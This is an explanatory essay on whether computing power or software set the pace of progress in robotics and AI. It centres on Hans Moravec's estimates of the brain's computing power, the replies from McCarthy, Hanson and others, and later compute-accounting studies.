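# Whether computing power or software has set the pace of progress in robotics and AI

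## What would it mean for computing power or software to set the pace?

Since the 1970s, researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about what limits progress in their field. Some have blamed slow computers, and expected machines to see, move about and reason as people do once the hardware was fast enough. Others have blamed a shortage of ideas, arguing that the computers were already good enough but nobody knew how to program them. Researchers later came to see data, the recorded examples from which present-day systems learn, as another possible limit.

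Much of the older argument relies on comparing two machines. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, crossed a room full of obstacles, controlled by a computer that received its pictures by radio. It moved about a metre every ten to fifteen minutes, and *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) reports that a 20-metre course took about five hours. In July 1995 a minivan called Navlab 5 steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, according to *Look, Ma, No Hands* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). The researchers on board worked the throttle and brake, according to *Navlab 5* (Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute).

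Hans Moravec, who wrote the Cart's program as a doctoral student, attributed the difference to hardware. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, observes that research robots had made do with about one MIPS (million instructions per second) for decades, and that from about 1990 the figure rose rapidly through 10 and 100 to 1,000. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him from the start. McCarthy held that existing computers were adequate and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs ("humorously 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec (2004) remembers it in *Robot Predictions Evolution*). McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Those computers were roughly the class of machine that drove the Cart.

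### Computing power, methods and data

Computing power is the number of operations a machine can perform per second. Methods are the algorithms, model designs and training procedures, where a model is the program that training produces. Data is separate from methods, because two teams that use the same methods with different recordings can produce robots that behave very differently. This is clearest in imitation learning, where developers train a robot to reproduce recorded examples of a task done correctly.

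Computing power matters in two places, which are easy to confuse. The first is onboard compute, the computing power that a robot or vehicle carries and must act with in real time. A car at motorway speed has a fraction of a second to interpret a camera image, and a correct interpretation is useless if it comes late. The Cart's computer stood in the laboratory, so it was not strictly onboard, but the same constraint applied because the robot could go no faster than the computer could process its pictures.

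Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model before anyone uses it. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. A developer with slow machines can reach the same total by using more of them or running them longer.

The computing power a robot carries is small compared with the computation used to train a large AI model. NVIDIA rates its Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, at up to 2,070 trillion operations per second on very coarse four-bit numbers, within a power budget of 130 watts. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that training the 2020 language model GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Even if four-bit arithmetic were good enough for training, Jetson Thor would have to run at its peak rate for more than four and a half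 years to do that much computation. A robot does not have to do this training itself, because it can run a model that somebody else trained in a data centre.

Moravec and McCarthy argued mostly about computers that had to act in real time, whereas studies of neural networks from the past decade deal mostly with the computing power used for training, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

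### Three claims in one phrase

Moravec called computing power the "pacing factor" for AI. A pacing factor is the input whose growth determines when progress happens, because the other inputs are already sufficient or come easily once it arrives. People who say that hardware (or software) has been the main pacing factor may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

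The timing claim is that advances arrive when hardware reaches some threshold. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) writes that AI performance improves "at the same pace" as researchers get faster machines, and in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he describes the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". Evidence for this claim would be a match in timing between gains in what robots could do and gains in the speed of their computers.

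Measuring the available computing power requires deciding whose computer to count. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's machine or the fastest one available to any AI researcher, since computers much faster than one MIPS existed throughout the decades in question. Moravec answered that AI laboratories could almost never afford them. The parallel computers that a few laboratories received were a poor substitute. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop workstation delivered 20.

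The accounting claim is that one input supplied the larger share of a measured gain. It requires an estimate of how much each input grew and how much that growth contributed to the gain, while dates matter little. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) make such a claim in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They multiply the hardware and software gains behind language models since 2014 and assign slightly under two thirds of the total growth to hardware.

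The counterfactual claim is that extra hardware, or extra ideas, would have brought an advance sooner. This is the claim that matters to anyone deciding what to fund. Hanson used it to test Moravec's conviction. He argued that if computing power really sets the pace, a funder should dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the few who remain, and he asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

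Moravec replied with a small model. It assumes 1,000 researchers who cost $100,000 a year each, and each has a workstation that costs the same. The workstations start at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and AI with full human performance needs 100 million MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If the project dismisses half the researchers and doubles the computing power of the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. If it keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14.

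Moravec thought that ten people could not get through enough trial and error in the time, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He also granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 trillion operations per second overnight. So his considered view combined a claim about timing under the conditions of 1998 with a modest counterfactual claim that a company that gave its researchers much more computing power would speed the work up somewhat, though not in proportion. Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, an equation for the rate of successful trials given the speed of the machines and the number of people. Without one, the model gives the year in which the hardware will be ready, but not whether anybody will have worked out what to run on it.

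McCarthy had separated some of these claims in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He denied that more processing power would be sufficient, since the ideas of the day might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much. He also denied that it was necessary, since existing computers could do the job if people programmed them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec wanted. These positions are consistent, because more power could save time without being sufficient or necessary.

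### An invented robot

Suppose a robot must interpret a scene 1,000 times faster than it does today before it can drive at a useful speed. Over ten years, its hardware becomes 100 times faster, and better methods cut the number of operations per scene tenfold. These gains multiply (100 × 10 = 1,000), so the robot can now drive at a useful speed.

The natural scale for dividing credit between hardware and methods is logarithmic, because their gains multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Hardware's factor of 100 counts as two steps of ten and the methods' factor of 10 counts as one, so hardware has two thirds of the gain. But the robot needs both gains to drive. Without the hardware gain it would be 100 times too slow, and with the hardware gain alone it would still be ten times too slow.

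The shares also don't show what would have brought the date forward. Suppose both inputs grow at a steady rate over the ten years, but the project starts with an extra factor of ten. The robot then drives after six years and eight months, whether the extra factor came from faster chips or better methods. An earlier date therefore depends on which improvement somebody could actually have supplied, and at what price. A faster computer may have been on sale but too expensive for the laboratory. The better method may have been an idea that any good student could have had five years earlier, or one that nobody was close to finding. The two-thirds figure includes none of this, so even a well-measured accounting claim does not settle a counterfactual one.

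The shares also don't show which factor set the pace. Suppose the better methods are ready by the second year, but hardware improves gradually and reaches its hundredfold gain only in the tenth. The robot can then drive as soon as the hardware is ready, so hardware is the pacing factor. If the fast chips come in the second year and the methods in the tenth, the pacing factor is methods, even though the shares are still two thirds and one third.

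The shares also depend partly on convention. On an ordinary scale, the robot's speed rises from 1 to 1,000, a gain of 999. Hardware accounts for 99 of that gain if it is counted first and 990 if it is counted second, which leaves 900 or 9 for methods. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages each input's contribution over every possible order. It would give hardware about 55 per cent here, compared with 67 per cent on the logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues use a Shapley calculation alongside their simpler multiplication of gains.

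### Software in units of computing power

Studies of modern AI usually write the multiplication down as a formula:

*effective compute = training compute × software efficiency*

Software efficiency is how many times less training compute a model needs to reach a given capability than it would with some earlier reference software. If developers use 100 times the training compute and their software is ten times as efficient, they in effect have 1,000 times the compute. Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the common name for this, "algorithmic progress", is a bit of a misnomer, because better data also lowers the requirement, and the formula has no separate term for data.

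The same arithmetic applies to a robot's onboard computing. In 1992 Moravec's group found ways to calculate three-dimensional maps with a hundredth of the computation. By 2000, Moravec reports, a 1,000 MIPS computer could process more than one camera view per second. Without those methods, it would have taken about 100,000 MIPS.

Researchers measure the benefit of a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match that benefit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare a model's performance with and without the improvement at the same training compute, C. They then estimate the compute, C′, at which the unimproved model would have performed as well as the improved one. The gain is C′ divided by C, so if the unimproved model would have needed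 five times the compute, the gain is 5.

The figure of 5 applies to that test and perhaps to no other. Teaching a model to use a calculator may help a great deal with arithmetic and not at all with translation, whereas extra training tends to help with most tasks at once. *Effective compute* has the same limitation, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats it as a relative measure that is meaningful only after someone has chosen a standard of performance.

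Estimating C′ often means reading it off a curve, since nobody wants to pay for the larger model just to make the comparison. The curve is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. Ho and colleagues start from this one, for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text. N is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the amount of text it trains on. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of real models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Under this formula, error falls smoothly as the model and its data grow, but each further reduction takes a larger increase. If α were one half, for example, developers would have to quadruple the size of the model to halve the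 part of the error that comes from its limited size. Ho and colleagues then represent software progress by making N and D count for more each year, as though the model and its data were larger than they are.

All this treats software efficiency at any given date as the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the compute-equivalent gain vary with the amount of training compute. A change in methods is a scale-dependent improvement if its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute.

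Suppose the new method makes the invented robot only twice as fast on the old computer, but ten times as fast on the new one. If we credit hardware first, it accounts for a 100-fold gain and the method for a 10-fold gain, so hardware's share on the logarithmic scale is two thirds, as before. If we credit the method first, it accounts for a 2-fold gain and hardware for a 500-fold gain, so hardware's share rises to nine tenths. The shares now depend on the order, even on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who tried the method in the early years would also have seen the speed merely double, and might reasonably have dropped it.

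Historical records are weak evidence about such counterfactuals. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A list of released models is not enough to tell what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of the time, so someone would have to run the experiment.

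## Why did Hans Moravec argue that computers were too slow?

Moravec came to his view through computer vision. In the early 1970s he was writing programs at Stanford that judged distance by comparing pictures of the same scene. He recalls that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was "hugely insufficient" to do even this in real time. He concluded that doing the work of a whole nervous system would take far more computing power, and he set out to estimate how much.

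In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than the human brain. He thought this gap was distorting AI research and was a major reason for its disappointing progress.

### The estimate of 1976

Moravec started from vision because physiologists had studied the nerve layers near the retina in some detail. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels. Each thin layer of neurons applies a simple operation to the whole image, such as detecting edges or movement. The part of the brain that handles vision is about 1,000 times as thick as one of these layers, so he assumed it applies about 1,000 operations to every image. The eye can handle about ten images a second, which makes about 10,000 full-image operations a second.

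Even with tightly hand-written code, the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture of 256 × 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large and would take 160 seconds. At that rate, the PDP-10 would need 1.6 million seconds (10,000 operations × 160 seconds), or more than eighteen days, to do what the human visual system does in one second.

Moravec cut this figure about tenfold because a general-purpose computer can skip operations that a particular part of a picture does not need. By his revised estimate, matching human vision would take roughly 100,000 PDP-10s. The least certain input is the 1,000 operations per image, since he had to assume that the whole visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina.

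For the whole brain he used a cruder method, which ignores what neurons compute and counts how often they can switch. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion changes a second. A similar count of the states the PDP-10 could reach gives at most about 10 million a second. This makes the brain a few million times faster, which Moravec rounded to a million. He later gave up this method. In 1998, replying to commentary by Hanson and others, he wrote that counting switching events was not very useful, because a system's structure makes a huge difference to how much finished computation each switch yields.

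Moravec expected the gap to close in about ten years. In 1976 a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 when bought in large quantities. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines. He devoted much of the essay to a network for connecting them.

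### More power as a way to find better methods

Moravec argued that researchers could make up for slow computers with ingenuity, but that progress would be slow. He compared the problem with the history of flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but it was "heartbreakingly difficult" for anyone whose engine was too weak for its weight, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and designers learned most of their aerodynamics after they had some poor aeroplanes to study.

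Moravec thought AI was in Langley's position. He believed researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, but no available computer could run them. Researchers instead spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. On a faster machine they could run rival schemes and compare the results, which would often suggest improvements. Moravec thought ideas mattered too, but that they came from trial and error, and slow computers allowed too few trials.

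Moravec believed that trial and error would be enough, partly because of how intelligence had evolved. Octopuses and birds developed considerable intelligence separately from mammals, which suggested to him that intelligence "need not be so difficult to construct" as people assumed. In 2000 he was still arguing that robots could develop in small steps, as animals had, without any great theories. He had little patience with colleagues who wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, with a few laws to discover before anyone built anything, and McCarthy was closer to that view.

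The flight analogy has a weak point. A strong enough engine will lift a shingle because air pushes on any flat surface that moves through it at an angle, but a faster computer only makes a bad program give its wrong answers sooner. Moravec's argument therefore depends on the claim that brute-force solutions were already known. That was reasonable for chess, where a program can search through possible moves, but much less so for common sense, because nobody in 1976 had a program that would have shown common sense even after running for a year.

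### From the retina to the whole brain

In the 1980s Moravec redid the estimate from the retina, because engineers had by then written programs that did roughly the same job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, gives the version that became well known. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, signalling an edge or a movement in each, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

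*1 million detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000 MIPS*

*1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS*

The inputs to Moravec's estimate are rough. In 1998 he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would make the brain at least 30,000 times as large. In 2000 he described it as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which would make the brain about 50,000 times as large, and he allowed a few hundred instructions per detection instead of 100. His result was still near 100 million MIPS. Errors of this size hardly affect his argument, because he believed that computing power for a given price was doubling every year, and at that rate it triples in about nineteen months.

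The step from retina to brain is a bigger problem, and Moravec himself called it a "risky extrapolation". Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, objected that the retina is highly specialised and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He also preferred to scale by the number of neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would reduce the total to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS (Sandberg wrote that it would raise the total, apparently by mistake). But his own estimate, based on the number of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

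Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so brains should make the best use of each unit of volume. He admitted that his estimate for the whole brain could be too high, because the retina has to be thin and transparent and may pack in more computation than ordinary brain tissue, or too low, because better designs may have evolved elsewhere in the brain, where light does not need to pass through.

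Moravec also tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which used 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue as equal to a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly put one thirtieth of his brain's computing power to effective use in chess, and took the near-even match as support for the estimate.

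The comparison of Deep Blue with Kasparov is weak support for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain used that power to play chess. If the estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The comparison also assumes that Deep Blue's method used computation about as well as Kasparov's did.

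Moravec's estimate of the whole brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over his career. According to his 2004 account, his estimate based on switching was about 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴ (100 million MIPS).

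In a much longer study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) used a different method and reached a similar answer. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on a count of the signals that reach the brain's synapses, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent. Grace (2015) converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

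The agreement doesn't show that the retina method is sound. Carlsmith gave the method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because it is unclear how much computation would reproduce everything the retina does. Estimates based on some recent neural-network models of retinal cells are higher, though he considered them even weaker evidence.

### The ladder of abilities

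The brain estimate gave Moravec a destination. For evidence that robots were moving towards it as computers improved, he relied on thirty years of computer vision. In 1998 Moravec listed what programs could do with camera images at each level of computing power:

| Computing power | Ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot | Early vision programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
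| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features, such as roads | The long Navlab drives |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence for Moravec's argument. Programs could already pick parts out of a bin, but they needed about an hour on a 10 MIPS computer. That is about 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000 MIPS computer would execute in 3.6 seconds. Only speed was missing, so computing power set the pace for this task.

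Moravec's table stops at 10,000 MIPS because, as he wrote, "research careers are too short" for much more elaborate experiments. He estimated the brain's computing power to be 10,000 times greater. For most of what people do, nobody had a program that worked but ran too slowly, so the upper part of his scale was a guess based on the lower part.

Software methods changed along with hardware, even at the lower levels of computing power. The best programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted, but Moravec observed that at 100 MIPS programs had so many adjustable settings that learning procedures set them better than programmers could. Similarly, programs for reading printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, and later ones learned unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, used a 15 MIPS workstation with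 100 MIPS of special circuitry, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. It needed both those recordings and more computing power than a 1 MIPS computer could provide.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers improved enormously in the decades after 1960, but AI had little to show for it, which is hard to explain if computing power sets the pace. Moravec answered that AI researchers did not get the improvement. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

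In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributes AI's slow computers to how much laboratories could spend on each machine. In the mid-1960s, when the United States was spending heavily on defence research after the launch of Sputnik, AI programs ran on $10 million supercomputers. After the Vietnam War, laboratories had to make do with $1 million machines. By the early 1980s they were buying $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. The price per machine fell about as fast as computers improved, so researchers got many more computers but hardly any faster ones. Around 1990 prices could fall little further, and power per machine began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998 by Moravec's figures. In the same years machines began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

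In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) wrote that the largest scientific computers of the mid-1970s were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost about 20 times as much, which AI laboratories could not afford. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) grants that mobile robot research "might have blossomed sooner" on supercomputers, but argues that there would have been little point, because a robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, who cost perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

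The end of the freeze fits Moravec's theory, but the timing could be a coincidence. His best evidence that it wasn't is that a few fields with faster computers escaped the freeze. Computer manufacturers lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and oil companies and intelligence agencies could pay for their own. Chess programs improved steadily from 1956 to 1997, including the decades when the rest of AI was stuck. These fields are a little like a control group, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the progress in chess came from hardware.

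Hanson pointed out a flaw in this comparison. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computer speed limited progress in those fields. They chose problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how many facts and rules a program contained. If they were right, progress in chess would follow computer speed but progress in their own fields would not, so the success of chess would not be evidence about those fields. Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that the unconscious part needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, though he agreed that larger systems would need much more experimentation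 and data gathering.

Researchers were also partly responsible for the freeze. Moravec attributed it mainly to necessity, but also to habit and to "a lingering opinion" that the early machines should have been powerful enough. Someone who believes that progress is limited by ideas has good reason to buy ten ordinary computers for ten people rather than one fast one. The belief that hardware did not matter therefore helped to keep the hardware slow, and the field never properly tested that belief.

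Some progress continued while computing power was flat. Around 1970 the Stanford Cart could follow a white line, using a computer that did about 250,000 calculations a second. By 1980, with a computer about four times as fast and a much more complex program, it could cross an obstacle course. Once computing power began to grow again, methods kept improving alongside hardware. Between 1980 and 2000 the computers behind Moravec's robots became about 1,000 times faster, and in 1992 his group cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps a hundredfold.

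The evidence that computing power limited progress is good for vision and navigation, where slow machines clearly held programs back. It is poor for reasoning and common sense, where AI programs had about as much computing power as in other fields, but nobody could identify a method that would have worked with more.

### Has the hardware arrived on time?

Moravec changed his forecast dates as his estimate of the computing power needed rose and as he lost hope of a large government project. The table draws on his 2004 recollections and his published forecasts.

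| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1976 | 10¹² | Many small processors linked together | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

The two early forecasts depended on a crash programme that nobody funded. The later ones needed only the ordinary fall in prices, and they have been quite accurate. Moravec reports that as early as 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed more than 10¹³ operations per second and cost about $6 million. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (2009) noted that graphics chips offered about two trillion operations per second for around $500. Its author had expected a brain-scale machine, by Moravec's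 estimate, to cost $1,000 around 2020, but now thought that a hobbyist could already afford one.

Moravec later became more cautious. Grace quotes him as saying in 2009 that computing costs were falling more slowly and that the gap would take another 20 or 30 years to close. She found no sign of a slowdown, and prices in 2015 were roughly in line with his 1990s chart.

By 2020, according to Carlsmith, about $10,000 would buy a V100, an NVIDIA chip capable of about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the chip matches Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, at ten times his target price of $1,000. On Grace's conversion, a third of the chip's computing power would be enough, at about $3,000. Grace estimated in 2015 that computing became ten times cheaper every four years. At that rate, the price of matching Moravec's estimate would fall to $1,000 between 2022 and 2024,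 and at half that rate it would get there by 2028 at the latest. Moravec's forecast of cheap machines in the 2020s therefore looks about right. NVIDIA rates its robot computer, Jetson Thor, at about twenty times Moravec's figure, though only for four-bit arithmetic.

These chips reach such speeds only on work that suits them, such as running neural networks, whereas Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmarks of ordinary programs. Memory, the other half of his estimate, has lagged far behind. He held that a well-balanced computer has about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Personal computers in 2026 typically have some tens of gigabytes of working memory, thousands of times less.

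### What a hardware date says about software

Moravec thought that people would still have to write the programs once the hardware was ready, and he tried to estimate that engineering effort separately. In 2003 he reasoned that evolution had taken about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and that robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years. At the same pace, robots would need about 35 years to cover the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry, which points to the late 2030s. But he had compared robots with guppies largely by the MIPS rating of the robots' computers, so this estimate partly repeated his hardware forecast.

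His forecasts for robots are a more direct test, because they specify both an ability and the computing power it needs. In 2000 Moravec suggested that the first "universal robots", which owners could program for almost any simple chore, might arrive by 2010 with 5,000 MIPS. By 2003 he had changed this to 2020 and 10,000 MIPS. On his own figures, an ordinary home computer had about 10,000 MIPS by 2009, eleven years before the revised date, but at the end of 2020 there was still no robot that could do almost any simple chore.

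Grace applied a similar test to the whole brain. At 2015 prices, renting the computing power in Moravec's estimate would have cost about $3 an hour, far less than most workers in rich countries. If he was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Higher estimates of the brain's computing power only delay the date when that revolution should have come. Ten V100s would supply the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, at less than $4 an hour over three years of constant use, not counting electricity and the rest of the computer. Even 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would cost about $380 an hour, below the price at which Moravec had ruled out supercomputers for robots.

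A defender of Moravec can reply that his thresholds were too low, and that may be correct. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ rather than 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, the requirement for every animal on his scale rises by a factor of about 30, and a robot with a lizard's abilities needs 300,000 MIPS instead of 10,000. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can explain a missed date by raising the estimate. At Grace's rate of price decline, Carlsmith's range of estimates alone shifts the predicted date by up to sixteen years.

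Others at the time thought Moravec was leaving something out. Włodzisław Duch, a physicist who joined Hanson in commenting on the 1998 paper, considered both speed and the right structure necessary. He recalled that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and that little had come of it. Moravec's own guess about structure turned out badly. He told Sandberg that for robots, programs specialised for particular situations seemed "much superior" to neural networks, which later became the basis of most robot learning.

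*Hans Moravec*, a page of extracts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two explanations for why the AI had not arrived. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's work suggests that Moravec overlooked training. She estimated that a human-level program might need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, fairly close to his figure, but around 10³³ FLOP to train. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks the mistake was more basic, because Moravec had no good reason to assume that an AI would need the same processing power as a brain.

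Moravec did give training some thought. In 1998 he imagined "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, which would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every machine. If the robot's computer matched his figure for the brain, the factory computer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is roughly ten times what it took to train GPT-3, and about 300 million times less than Cotra's estimate. But he forecast dates only for the cheap computer that would run the finished program, not for the factory computer that would have to train it.

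## What did those who put ideas first reply?

McCarthy replied to Moravec's essay of 12 May 1976 in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, which is in a computer file from 29 May. He doubted that extra power was either sufficient or necessary. He also attacked the claim that the rest of the essay depended on, that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to suggest a way to check it.

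### Running the program slowly

Moravec's figures were 1,000 operations per image and 160 seconds per operation on a PDP-10, so one image would take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model that McCarthy took to be five times as fast, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

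McCarthy thought a good program could do better still. Moravec had allowed a factor of 16 for operations that a program can skip, and McCarthy wanted a larger one. Even a factor of 16 would cut the PDP-10's time to 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

Running a program on a faster computer produces the same answer sooner. If somebody had had a program that could interpret a photograph as well as a person does and lacked only speed, they could have left it running over a weekend and shown the result, but nobody did. Programs did exist for some narrower tasks. The bin-picking programs that Moravec later cited pass McCarthy's test because they found the parts, although slowly.

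McCarthy's own position was harder to check. He thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision", but he had no such program to run. Running a program slowly can show that it doesn't work, but it can't rule out a working program that nobody has found yet.

The test also has weaknesses, though memory is less of a problem than it seems. Moravec said his figure of 160 seconds held only "if storage constraints permitted it". He put the PDP-10's entire memory at 9.4 million bits, and a million-pixel picture with 256 shades of grey takes up 8 million of them. But a program could have kept its pictures on disk. At the transfer rate Moravec gives, 6.4 million bits a second, fetching one would have taken little more than a second, compared with 160 seconds for the arithmetic.

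Debugging is a more serious problem, since nobody writes a vision program correctly the first time. A PDP-10 that took 160,000 seconds per picture and did nothing else would finish 197 pictures in a year. Moravec estimated that time-sharing left each user about a tenth of the machine, or about 20 pictures a year. A computer that matched his estimate of human vision would process a picture in a tenth of a second, and all 197 in about 20 seconds. This arithmetic supports his complaint that slow computers allowed too few trials.

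The test also assumes that somebody writes the program by hand. If a program instead had to learn to see from ten million pictures, at 160,000 seconds each, a single pass would take about 50,000 years. A researcher in 1976 who had thought of a good learning method could not have shown that it worked, so slow hardware might have caused the lack of a program.

For a robot, running slowly can also change the task. The Stanford Cart ran its navigation program so slowly that the sun moved while it computed. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, reports that the moving shadows disrupted the Cart's estimate of its position and made it fail. A stored photograph does not change while a program runs, so McCarthy's test is fairer to vision programs than to robots.

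McCarthy was therefore right that researchers had no finished solutions that only needed faster machines. But this does little to weaken Moravec's other argument, that faster machines would help people find solutions. McCarthy more or less accepted that argument in his remark about the shortest path to AI.

McCarthy also objected to Moravec's use of animals as evidence. Moravec had inferred that nerve nets must have overwhelming advantages, since all but the smallest animals have them. McCarthy answered that evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. He did not apply this argument to the estimate of the brain's computing power, but it is relevant there too, because an engineer might find a way for a machine to see or move around with much less computation than a brain uses. A decade later, Rodney Brooks was building robots that moved around with much less computation than the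 Cart.

### Robots with hardly any computer

Brooks took his doctorate at Stanford in 1981 and later led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He thought the problem was how researchers organised their programs. The best-known early mobile robots were the Cart, Hilare from Toulouse, and Shakey, which SRI built in California in the late 1960s. All three read their sensors, built a model of their surroundings, planned a path through the model and then moved.

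Brooks points out that these robots could use the most powerful computers available to their builders, because the computers did not have to be on board. The robots also worked in surroundings that hardly changed and that the builders had partly prepared, yet they were extremely slow. Most of the computation went into perception and the model rather than planning and acting. Moravec concluded from this that robots needed faster computers, whereas Brooks asked whether they needed the model.

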